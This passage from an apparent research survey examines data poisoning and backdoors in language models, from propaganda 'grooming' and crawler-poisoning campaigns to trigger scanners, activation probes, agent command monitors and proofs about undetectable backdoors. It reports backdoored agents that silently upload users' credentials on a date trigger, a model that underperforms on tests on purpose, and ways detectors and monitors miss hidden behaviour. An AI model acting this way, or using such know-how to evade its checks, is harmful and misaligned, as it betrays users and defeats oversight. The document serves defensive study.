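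All 34 citations came in answers to ten narrow prompts about details that mainstream media had hardly covered, and none in answers to three prompts about well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is "data voids", topics on which reliable information is scarce, and that there is little evidence of grooming. Their evidence that the effect is small is good, but their contrast between voids and grooming is less convincing. An adversary with a limited supply of text would do best to write about topics that nobody else has covered, so successful grooming would also show up mainly in answers to narrow questions. They allow that somebody may create a void on purpose. Ridl's *Informational policy* also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

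Later measurements fit this reading. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. The models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% and 71% of answers, out of 128 each. But Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), a larger automated audit, reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially when asked general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did present the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

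Both can be true because the questions differ. If one question in a thousand is about a data void, a 70% failure rate on those questions adds only 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate. But for someone who needs to know about an obscure local event, the 70% rate is the relevant one.

The language of a question can also affect which sources an AI assistant cites. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian, so Russian-speaking voters were far more exposed to these sources than their neighbours. Citing a source does not mean endorsing it, and the rate did not rise as the election approached. The researchers attributed the differences between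 languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

The problem extends beyond the Pravda network. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) describes a study of 3,000 answers from five models by the think tank Demos. About one in six answers supported or strengthened claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU has sanctioned. Another 31% used its stories without naming the source. A Mistral model confirmed a false story that senior Ukrainian officials were mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

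These results mostly concern what chatbots retrieve and write. They do not establish that propaganda has changed what any model learned in training. If the network's 3.6 million articles averaged 500 tokens and all of them got past the filters, they would make up roughly 0.018% of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Graf and colleagues tested a smaller share, 0.01%. Their largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 18.7 percentage points after pretraining but by only 3.3 after clean instruction training. The same may not hold for the network's articles, because that model was small and the clean data may contradict an opinion about aircraft makers more often than a story about an obscure Ukrainian laboratory.

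The makers of TildeOpen have blocked the network's sites, and GDI suggests that chatbots use a regularly updated exclusion list. But *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), in which trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Removing the original source therefore doesn't contain a claim once other sites have repeated it.

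### The movement to poison web crawlers

Some opponents of AI companies want to spoil the text that the companies' crawlers collect from web pages for training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement in August 2026 that hoped to make future models less useful by feeding them enough misleading or corrupted material. No public measurement shows that the movement has made a commercial model worse.

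The movement's goal is also one of the hardest to reach. Halder and colleagues' results imply that a large corpus protects the biggest companies. To supply 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus, the movement would need about six million pages of the length Souly and colleagues used, even if no filter removed any of them. The same pages would do more harm to a smaller developer with less data and weaker filters. Planting a trigger phrase would take far fewer pages, but if the phrase only makes a chatbot write gibberish, hardly any users will notice.

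The article warns of collateral damage. This risk exists whether or not the movement succeeds against the big companies. If a protester publishes a page with false medical advice, people can read it that day, and a chatbot that searches the web can repeat it. A site owner can show the false text only to crawlers, which protects human visitors but not people who use a system that relies on what the crawlers collect.

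### Chinese open-weight models

A company that builds on an open-weight model from a Chinese developer relies on parameters it cannot fully inspect, so it is exposed to any fault the developer may have planted. Proving deliberate corruption would require finding a harmful behaviour in a model and evidence that the developer, or someone else with access to the training, put it there on purpose. The newsletter siliconsandstudio states that no public evidence establishes a hidden backdoor in any named Chinese open-weight model. Semgrep said in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in any widely used open model.

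Exposure is still a legitimate concern, because a company that depends on a model suffers more if the model is corrupt. But a developer that wanted to sabotage foreign companies would have to put the backdoor in files that its domestic customers also use, and it could lose most of its foreign market if the backdoor were discovered even once. A downloaded model also stays the same, though each new version brings a new risk. siliconsandstudio adds that a buyer who screens only by nationality can still get a poisoned model or adapter from a domestic supplier.

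### Military systems

There is no publicly confirmed case of an adversary corrupting a military AI system through its training data or parameters. White argues that military and civilian bodies share data, which could give an adversary a route to do so.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened. An adversary whose backdoor works has good reason to keep quiet, and a deployer that finds one may not want to reveal that its weapons are unreliable. When a drone hits the wrong vehicle, investigators may blame bad weather, poor training data or the operator, since any of these can cause the same error as a backdoor. Older sabotage stayed secret for years. Masterman's account was published 27 years after he wrote it, and Weiss's was published 14 years after he proposed his scheme.

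Suppose, using invented percentages, that deployers notice half of all successful attacks, investigators trace a fifth of those to sabotage, and governments publish a fifth of those findings. Each successful attack then has a 2% chance of becoming a confirmed public case. If there had been ten such attacks, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 82%. Someone who initially thought ten attacks and no attacks equally likely would still put the chance of ten at about 45% after hearing of none. However, secrecy is not evidence that attacks have happened.

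## What tests can show about a trained model

The argument's third premise is that the deployer cannot reliably detect the corruption or its effects in advance. A deployer may want to know whether a model is corrupted, what triggers the corruption, or whether the corruption is active now, and answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A monitor that blocks a malicious command when an agent issues it protects the server, even if nobody learns what triggered the command. If a scan shows that a model is corrupted, the deployer has enough reason to reject it, but an investigator may still not know whom the adversary meant to hurt.

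### What a clean record proves

A deployer who runs n independent tests and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, that limit is about 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. If the trigger is next year's date and every test carries today's, more of the same tests will not reveal it. Even a trigger that can turn up by chance is easy to miss. If it occurs once in a million inputs, 100,000 tests have about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999999^100,000). A fleet that makes two million observations a day processes 100,000 inputs in 72 minutes. The deployer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at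 least once.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a trigger can be the name of a tool or a set of permissions, so testing a model in a chat window cannot show that the same model is safe inside an agent.

Standard benchmarks have the same weakness. The poisoned agents of Hu and colleagues scored about as well as clean ones. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. On 18 benchmarks, the average scores of the larger poisoned agents were within 0.6 percentage points of the original model's. Four tests of truthfulness, bias and safety could not reliably distinguish the poisoned agents from a clean agent trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half. With the trigger present, the poisoned agents made the malicious upload on at least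 99.6% of requests, and at the standard setting none of their replies mentioned it.

Checking the agents' commands would have worked better than reading their replies. One of the smaller agents made the upload on 0.3% of requests even without the trigger, so a test of 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a 95% chance of exposing it. Pallakonda and colleagues also raised the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At a high temperature, the poisoned agents made the upload on 2% to 4% of untriggered requests, while the clean twin never did. However, the team was searching for a known string, and a deployer who didn't know it would need another way to recognise a malicious command.

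In a larger study, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that poisoning did change scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness. Backdoors that slanted the model's opinions raised its score, while those that switched off refusals lowered it. The shifts reached about 10 percentage points. Pallakonda and colleagues saw a difference of at most 0.3 points on the same test with their 8-billion-parameter agent, so the effect probably depends on what the adversary plants. A deployer would also need a clean copy of the model with the same fine-tuning to know what score to expect.

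### Searching for the trigger

Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current language model, allows about a billion two-token triggers and more than 10²² five-token ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner, developed at Microsoft, that uses the model itself to produce a list of possible triggers.

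1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings. Models memorise some of their training data, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the output and cuts them into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.
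3. It places each candidate before a few test prompts and measures three signs of a trigger. The model's output becomes less varied, its usual answer becomes unlikely, and the rest of the prompt draws little on the candidate's tokens when the model processes it.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a hateful sentence, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When it missed a model, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or was not among the final ten.

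Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, the true rate could be as high as 21%. If the rate is 5% and a public hub scans 10,000 models, ten of them corrupted, the scanner would flag about nine corrupted models and 500 clean ones. Each alarm comes with a string that a person can try, which makes false alarms easier to dismiss.

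The researchers say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and this is true of the first two steps. But in the third step they weighted the signs differently for repeated sentences and for insecure code, and in the last step they used a different measure for each. A deployer would have to try several such measures, and could still lack one for the behaviour the adversary had planted.

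The scanner's task was easier because backdoors could also be set off by inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time, so the scanner did not need to recover the whole trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only through a company's servers cannot scan it. The scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. Microsoft recommends using it as one part of a broader defence.

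Its first step also depends on the model having memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for such leaks in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. This may be because about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments.

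Hughes and colleagues tested what a defender could do knowing which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. They put each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by how often the behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. The trigger was already on the list, so this shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. Search methods that started without the trigger never recovered it, and instead found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, much like adversarial inputs.

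Strings that cause the same behaviour as the trigger can hide it. In one model that had learned to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so ranking first did not set the trigger apart. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of the false candidates by measuring how strongly each string disturbed the link between the model's parameters and the behaviour in question. They also found that a backdoor they had trained on phrases referring to Joe Biden had spread beyond its design, responding to Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time.

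A trigger is even harder to recover when it is a meaning rather than a fixed string. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to work backwards from a known bad action to the circumstances that cause it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Even when a test recovers a trigger, the person judging it may not recognise it. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition in which teams reconstructed 16 triggers planted in an image classifier, and 100 people tried to identify the reconstructions from eight options. With one of the better methods, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised wood grain, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

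### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as its input. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, h. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of them, w·h. One way to choose the weights is

w = (average h when the backdoor is active) − (average h when it is not)

A high probe score means the current input resembles those that activate the backdoor. Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

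In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on sleeper-agent models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 0.99, although the examples used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. This matters because a defender who doesn't know the trigger has no examples of it. But the test inputs did include the trigger, so the result shows only that a probe can recognise a backdoor as it becomes active. It doesn't show that a probe can find a backdoor before the trigger appears.

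Reese and colleagues used labelled examples of the trigger to fit probes to 40 language models with 32 layers each. The AUROC averaged 0.935 at the best layer for each backdoor. The result depended mainly on where the adversary's text appeared during training. The average was 0.998 when that text came directly after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. In most cases the signal was already present by the fourth layer, before the model had written any of its answer.

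A probe that looks for harmful requests in general may miss one that contains a backdoor's trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger moves the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one. This shift could mislead the probe, and it may also be how the backdoor gets past the model's refusals.

Even a probe with high scores can raise far more false alarms than correct ones if the trigger is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary ones. If the trigger occurs once in a million inputs, the probe will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real activation. A deployer could still use it to send doubtful cases to a slower check, but could not shut the system down at every alarm.

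### Comparing the suspect with another model

If the deployer has a copy of the model from before the suspected corruption, it can give both versions the same prompts and compare them. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a model with 360 million parameters. When the prompt gave the year as 2024, the backdoor made the model write database code that attackers could exploit. Kumar subtracted the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's and trained a second network to break the difference into separate features.

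The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, meaning that every input it flagged contained the trigger, but it flagged only a quarter of the triggered inputs. The scoring rule limited recall to 0.25, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, which is 125, and 500 inputs contained the trigger. But to pick out the best feature among thousands, Kumar needed to know which inputs contained the trigger, and a defender would not know that.

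Comparing parameters directly is harder, because any fine-tuning changes them. Pallakonda and colleagues measured how far the parameters of each poisoned agent and its clean twin had moved from those of the original model. The largest shift in the poisoned agent with 4 billion parameters was 2.2 times the largest in its twin. For the agent with 8 billion, it was about 1.5 times. A deployer could make this comparison only by knowing the suspect model's training recipe and using it to train a clean twin. The researchers think a model hub could do this but an ordinary user could not.

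Haselhorst and colleagues removed the need for the exact original. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with a public model that the defender trusts, called the anchor. The defender trains the anchor to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts by minimising the average of

Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖²

Here s(x) is the suspect's internal activity on prompt x at one layer, r(x) is the anchor's, and the sum runs over the layers. The anchor learns how the suspect processes harmless prompts. These almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor does not learn the hidden behaviour. The defender then runs a wider set of prompts through both models and examines those on which the models still disagree.

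One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts each, and the group about Harry Potter stood out most, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. Prompts about obsession with other fictional works also scored unusually high. A defender who didn't know about the backdoor would have had two good clues to its trigger.

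The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models, four of which came from other research groups. When the researchers supplied the actual triggers, disagreement was at least 6.9 standard deviations above its usual level on the better of their two measures. The method also worked on a model that deliberately did badly on tests. The signal was weak for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

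The method was tested only on suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it assumes that the anchor is clean. If the suspect and the anchor come from different developers, they may refuse different requests, which can look like tampering. With ordinary prompts, the method is not expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. The test was slightly easier than a real audit because the researchers asked the language model that wrote the 518 groups to include a few subjects close to the triggers, although the model had no information about any backdoor.

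### Watching what an agent does

A deployer can also check each command before it runs, without examining the model's internals. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this in two stages. A small classifier screens every command in about four milliseconds, and a language model then reads the conversation behind the most suspicious ones to judge whether the user's request called for them. In a test on 10,007 commands, the full monitor and the classifier alone both caught every malicious upload, but the full monitor wrongly flagged only 1.73% of legitimate commands, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone.

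All the malicious commands in the test were copies of one upload, so the perfect score shows only that the monitor reliably detected that upload in different conversations. The result is still encouraging because the upload was not in the classifier's training data. However, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would cause about 17 false alarms, and people who see that many may start approving flagged commands without checking them.

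This kind of monitor is useful when corruption shows up as an unusual action, but less so when the corrupted output looks like ordinary work. For example, a coding agent might write the code a user asked for but include a subtle security flaw, or a targeting classifier might label a bus as a tank. To catch those errors, the deployer needs an independent way to check the code or the target.

### What the TrojAI programme concluded

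The most sustained attempt to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. It began in 2020 and at first focused on finding backdoors in finished models, because organisations often get models from others and cannot inspect how they were trained. A second phase, from 2022, added work on removing backdoors. Test teams planted the backdoors and separate teams built detectors. The programme then ran the detectors on models their builders had not seen.

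In their final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a set of reference models, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing power, but the researchers consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images needed substantial changes before they worked on text.

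They judge language models much more harshly, calling them a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. In their view, this makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Less than two weeks after the report's date, Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner, which recovered triggers from language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner's results are compatible with the report's view, since it searched for short, fixed phrases and the report's greatest concern is triggers that are not phrases.

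The report recommends that organisations set up teams to attack their own models before using them in critical roles. It also recommends checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs and monitoring systems in use, because no single safeguard is enough.

### Removing a backdoor

Defenders may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. The methods their programme tried could reduce the threat, but a defender could not be certain that nothing remained.

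Further training works best when the defender knows what to train against, as Souly and colleagues did with their German-language backdoor. Without that knowledge, the results are erratic, as in the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*.

Two newer methods do not require knowing the trigger. One is targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well regardless. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved removal, though the defender still has to decide which behaviour counts as bad. The other, from Lin, Yu and colleagues in *Backdoor Collapse*, is to plant additional backdoors with known triggers. They observed that the unknown backdoor and the new ones then cluster together in the model's internal activity. Training the model to respond normally to the known triggers is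 meant to disable the unknown backdoor as well.

Another approach, pruning, deletes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor occupies only a few of them. Hughes and colleagues found that how well pruning worked depended on the backdoor.

| Hidden behaviour | Parts deleted | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Effect on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
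| Answering harmful requests | Half of the attention heads | 21% | 10% | Kept about three quarters of the original score |
| Answering harmful requests | Half of the MLP layers | 21% | 7% | Kept about three quarters of the original score |
| Hostile tone | Half of the heads or layers | 46% | 26% | Fell from 58% to 44% |
| Hostile tone | 90% of the network | 46% | 61% to 81% | Fell to the level of guessing |

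Deleting half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers, the two main kinds of component in a language model, weakened the first backdoor considerably. But it also lowered the model's score by a quarter, which few deployers would accept. The hostile tone was no easier to remove than the model's general knowledge, and it became more common once little else remained of what the model had learned.

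One reason for such failures may be that the part of a model that recognises the trigger is not always the part that produces the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not control the language of the reply. Deleting certain other features suppressed the switch. A defender who deletes the features that respond to the trigger may therefore fail to remove the behaviour.

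A defender who doesn't know the trigger also can't check whether any of these repairs worked. Replacing the model is safer than repairing it if the deployer has an alternative that does not come from the same corrupted source.

### Backdoors planted by the researchers who look for them

The main weakness of this evidence is that researchers mostly test detectors on backdoors they planted themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of their 47 corrupted models, and the other two came from another researcher's public experiments. Researchers have little choice, because *Compositional Threat Analysis*, which reviewed evidence up to August 2026, found no publicly confirmed case of a learned backdoor in a released model. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors made for a study may be easier to find than ones an adversary has tried to hide.

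One likely reason is the amount of poison. All the backdoors in this table went in during fine-tuning.

| Study | Models | Share of the fine-tuning data that was poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 50% |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion parameters | 50% |
| Kumar | 360 million parameters | 40% |
| Hughes and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion parameters | 1% to 10%, mostly 10% |
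| Haselhorst and colleagues (own backdoors) | 7 billion parameters | About 5% |
| Reese and colleagues (probes) | 32 layers | 1% or 2% |

In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest corpus. The number of poisoned examples differs less between studies than their share of the data, but some of these studies still used more than 250. Kumar used 2,000, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used about 1,300 for the hateful sentence. They also kept training until the models stopped improving, whereas a model in pretraining usually sees each document only once. A model may well remember 1,300 examples from a small dataset better than 250 pages from the web. A detector that relies on memorised poison may therefore do worse against an outsider who plants text online, but no study in the table tested that case.

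Researchers also tend to study backdoors that work well. To enter TrojAI's official language-model round, a corrupted model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95% of the time. Hu and colleagues' most successful agents ran the malicious command in 50.9% of single attempts, so they would not have qualified. Reese and colleagues note that an adversary may accept a lower success rate if many people use the model, and that such a backdoor may be harder to notice.

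Finally, a researcher who knows the answer can unintentionally tune a detector to it by choosing the threshold, layer or measure that happens to work. TrojAI guarded against this by using hidden models, and Haselhorst and colleagues did so to a lesser degree by testing four outside models. Neither safeguard shows how a detector would perform against an adversary who plants something different, and mathematical proofs show that some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test.

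## Whether good behaviour can be guaranteed against a determined adversary

Some mathematical proofs show that no practical test can find certain backdoors, while others show that a limited amount of corrupted data cannot change a system's answer. Both can be true because they assume different adversaries.

Assurance is evidence and argument sufficient to rely on a system's behaviour under a stated threat model. A guarantee therefore has the form

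for every adversary in the class 𝒜, Pr[the system misbehaves] ≤ δ

Here 𝒜 is the set of all adversaries that the threat model allows, and δ is the risk the deployer will accept. A guarantee for one 𝒜 may fail once the deployer adds a more capable adversary to the set. If 𝒜 includes someone who can swap the model for any other just before use, no guarantee about the model holds.

### Four grades of adversary

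| Adversary | What it can change | What it usually cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who posts on the web | Text that a developer may or may not collect | Filtering, training and everything after it |
| A data supplier | Examples and labels in a dataset the developer has chosen | The rest of the data and the training procedure |
| An insider at the developer | Data, code or parameters, depending on the job | Colleagues' checks and records |
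| The model's maker | Everything about the model, including the account of how it was made | What the deployer allows the model to do |

The grades are based on an adversary's access, not identity, so an intruder who takes over a training server is graded the same as an insider. Likewise, someone who alters an open-weight model and uploads it under a new name has the same control as a developer over the version that the next user downloads.

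### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied the adversary with the most control over a model, the party that trains it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and it could sell this service to applicants.

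They proved two main results. The first covers any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. Under that assumption, if one-way functions exist, no efficient test can distinguish the corrupted classifier from an uncorrupted one. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography relies on them. A test is efficient if the time it takes grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

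In the second result, the bank can inspect every parameter and all the training data, and efficient tests still fail. The result covers only two kinds of simple network, each with a single layer between input and output. For one kind, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption also used in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

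The first result concerns inspectors who see only a model's answers, and the second concerns networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values. Developers adjust every layer of a large language model over many training steps, so neither result shows that someone who has such a model's parameters could not find a backdoor in it. The results also do not show whether any existing model contains a backdoor. They do not apply to an outsider who only supplies data, since the researchers thought that poisoning would probably leave statistical traces.

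Later work has covered more kinds of network. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that the maker of a network with many layers can corrupt it and leave it so statistically similar to an honest one that even unlimited computing power would barely help anyone tell them apart. The maker can then take any input and produce a different one that the network treats as almost identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. The proof requires that the first layer is random and fixed, that the later layers do not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers, such as the brightness of pixels.

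Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, for one of the 2022 backdoors, people without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs stronger than the ones the key provides. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its maker any special power.

For language models, the theory so far proves what is possible in principle. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension by Kalavasis and colleagues that relies on obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. Obfuscation of the required strength is far too slow for practical use, and the proof also requires honest models to contain scrambled components. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* cites another 2024 result by Draguns and colleagues on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their adversary writes a hidden function into the model's parameters,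 which someone who only posts on the web or supplies data cannot do. A defender who can read all the parameters may still be unable to bring out the hidden behaviour.

### What an outsider cannot hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* describes a theoretical obstacle for an adversary who can only poison training data. Its proof covers poisoning in which the secret rule for what counts as a trigger affects training only through the labels of the examples. The argument has four steps.

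1. The adversary supplies m examples, some with the trigger and some without.
2. After training on them, the model recognises new inputs that contain the trigger.
3. The training procedure has therefore learned the adversary's rule from m examples.
4. A defender with m labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule.

If a rule is too hard for any defender to learn from examples, poisoning cannot teach it to the model either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. One secret rule depended on a single position in a list of 16 numbers. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The models memorised most of their training examples but, like the defenders,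 did no better than chance on new lists.

The proof assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, but a deployer who has never seen the backdoor activate has none. When the experimenters used an existing search method to obtain examples, the defender needed more examples as the trigger became more complicated. Most attempts to reconstruct triggers made of ten strings failed.

This affects the argument's third premise, that the deployer cannot reliably detect the corruption in advance. If an outsider poisons the data in this way, the premise depends on the trigger being hard to find in practice, and better methods might make it easier to find. If the model's maker plants the corruption, some proofs show that detection is impossible, but the proofs that hold even when the deployer can fully inspect the model cover models quite unlike the chatbots and agents people use.

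### Defending without finding the backdoor first

A deployer who can recognise a trigger when it arrives may not need to know whether the model is corrupted. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The adversary chooses a function that gives yes-or-no answers, and the trigger is chosen at random. The adversary then alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

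If the defender has unlimited computing power, its smallest achievable chance of error is roughly proportional to d·ε, up to the 50% it would get by guessing. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions of that type can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is a million, the defender should nearly always win when ε is one in a billion, since d·ε is then 0.001, but may do no better than guessing when ε is one in a million.

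A rare trigger is the hardest kind to find by testing, but it is easier to recognise when it appears in an input. This is because the defender predicts the original function's answer from the suspect function's answers to ordinary inputs, and a rare backdoor corrupts few of those answers.

With realistic computing power, the defence works for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently. For decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, provided that ordinary inputs are uniformly random. But for general programs of moderate size, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defence exists if strong obfuscation is possible. Their positive results also require the trigger to be random. If the adversary could choose it, the defender might be unable to distinguish adding a backdoor from removing one. Real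 adversaries choose their triggers, so these results give a deployer little direct assurance.

Another possibility is to remove the corruption without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add 47 and 38, keeping only the last two digits, a user picks a random number, say 71, and asks the program for 47 + 71, which gives 18, and 38 − 71, which gives 67. The program then adds these to get 85, the right answer. All three calculations are correct together at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

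This works because addition has a known structure, which lets the user replace a question the adversary may have targeted with random ones. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. The defence assumes only that the model has a level of accuracy the deployer can check, and it needs no access to the model's parameters. But nobody has a comparable formula for the right reply to a request in ordinary language, and the researchers call their results preliminary evidence for real systems.

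The 2022 paper suggested the cruder remedy of adding random noise to several copies of an input and averaging the model's answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is larger than the change that activates it. But a maker who knows how much noise the deployer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Developers can get a guarantee against a limited number of corrupted training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only the example's content, and the developer trains one model on each group. The models then vote on every new input. Adding or removing one example affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

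If the winning answer gets v₁ votes and the runner-up gets v₂, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the result is

r = (v₁ − v₂)/2

rounded down, with a possible difference of one depending on how the system breaks ties. Suppose 1,000 models vote on an object, and 700 call it a bus while 300 call it a tank. Then r is about 200. If the adversary adds 250 corrupted examples, it could move 250 votes and the tank would win by 550 to 450.

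The attack might well fail, because the calculation assumes that every corrupted example lands in a different group and completely controls that group's model. Changing an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the same vote protects against only about 100 changed examples.

Even if an adversary has already added up to r examples to the developer's data, the vote gives the same answer as it would have without them. That answer may still be wrong, since the guarantee covers only the adversary's influence. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on models trained without poisoned data.

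Levine and Feizi tested the method on small images. For at least half of the test images, they could guarantee that the answer would not change if an adversary added or removed up to the following numbers of training images.

| Task | Guaranteed against |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | More than 500 |
| German traffic signs | 20 |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 9 |

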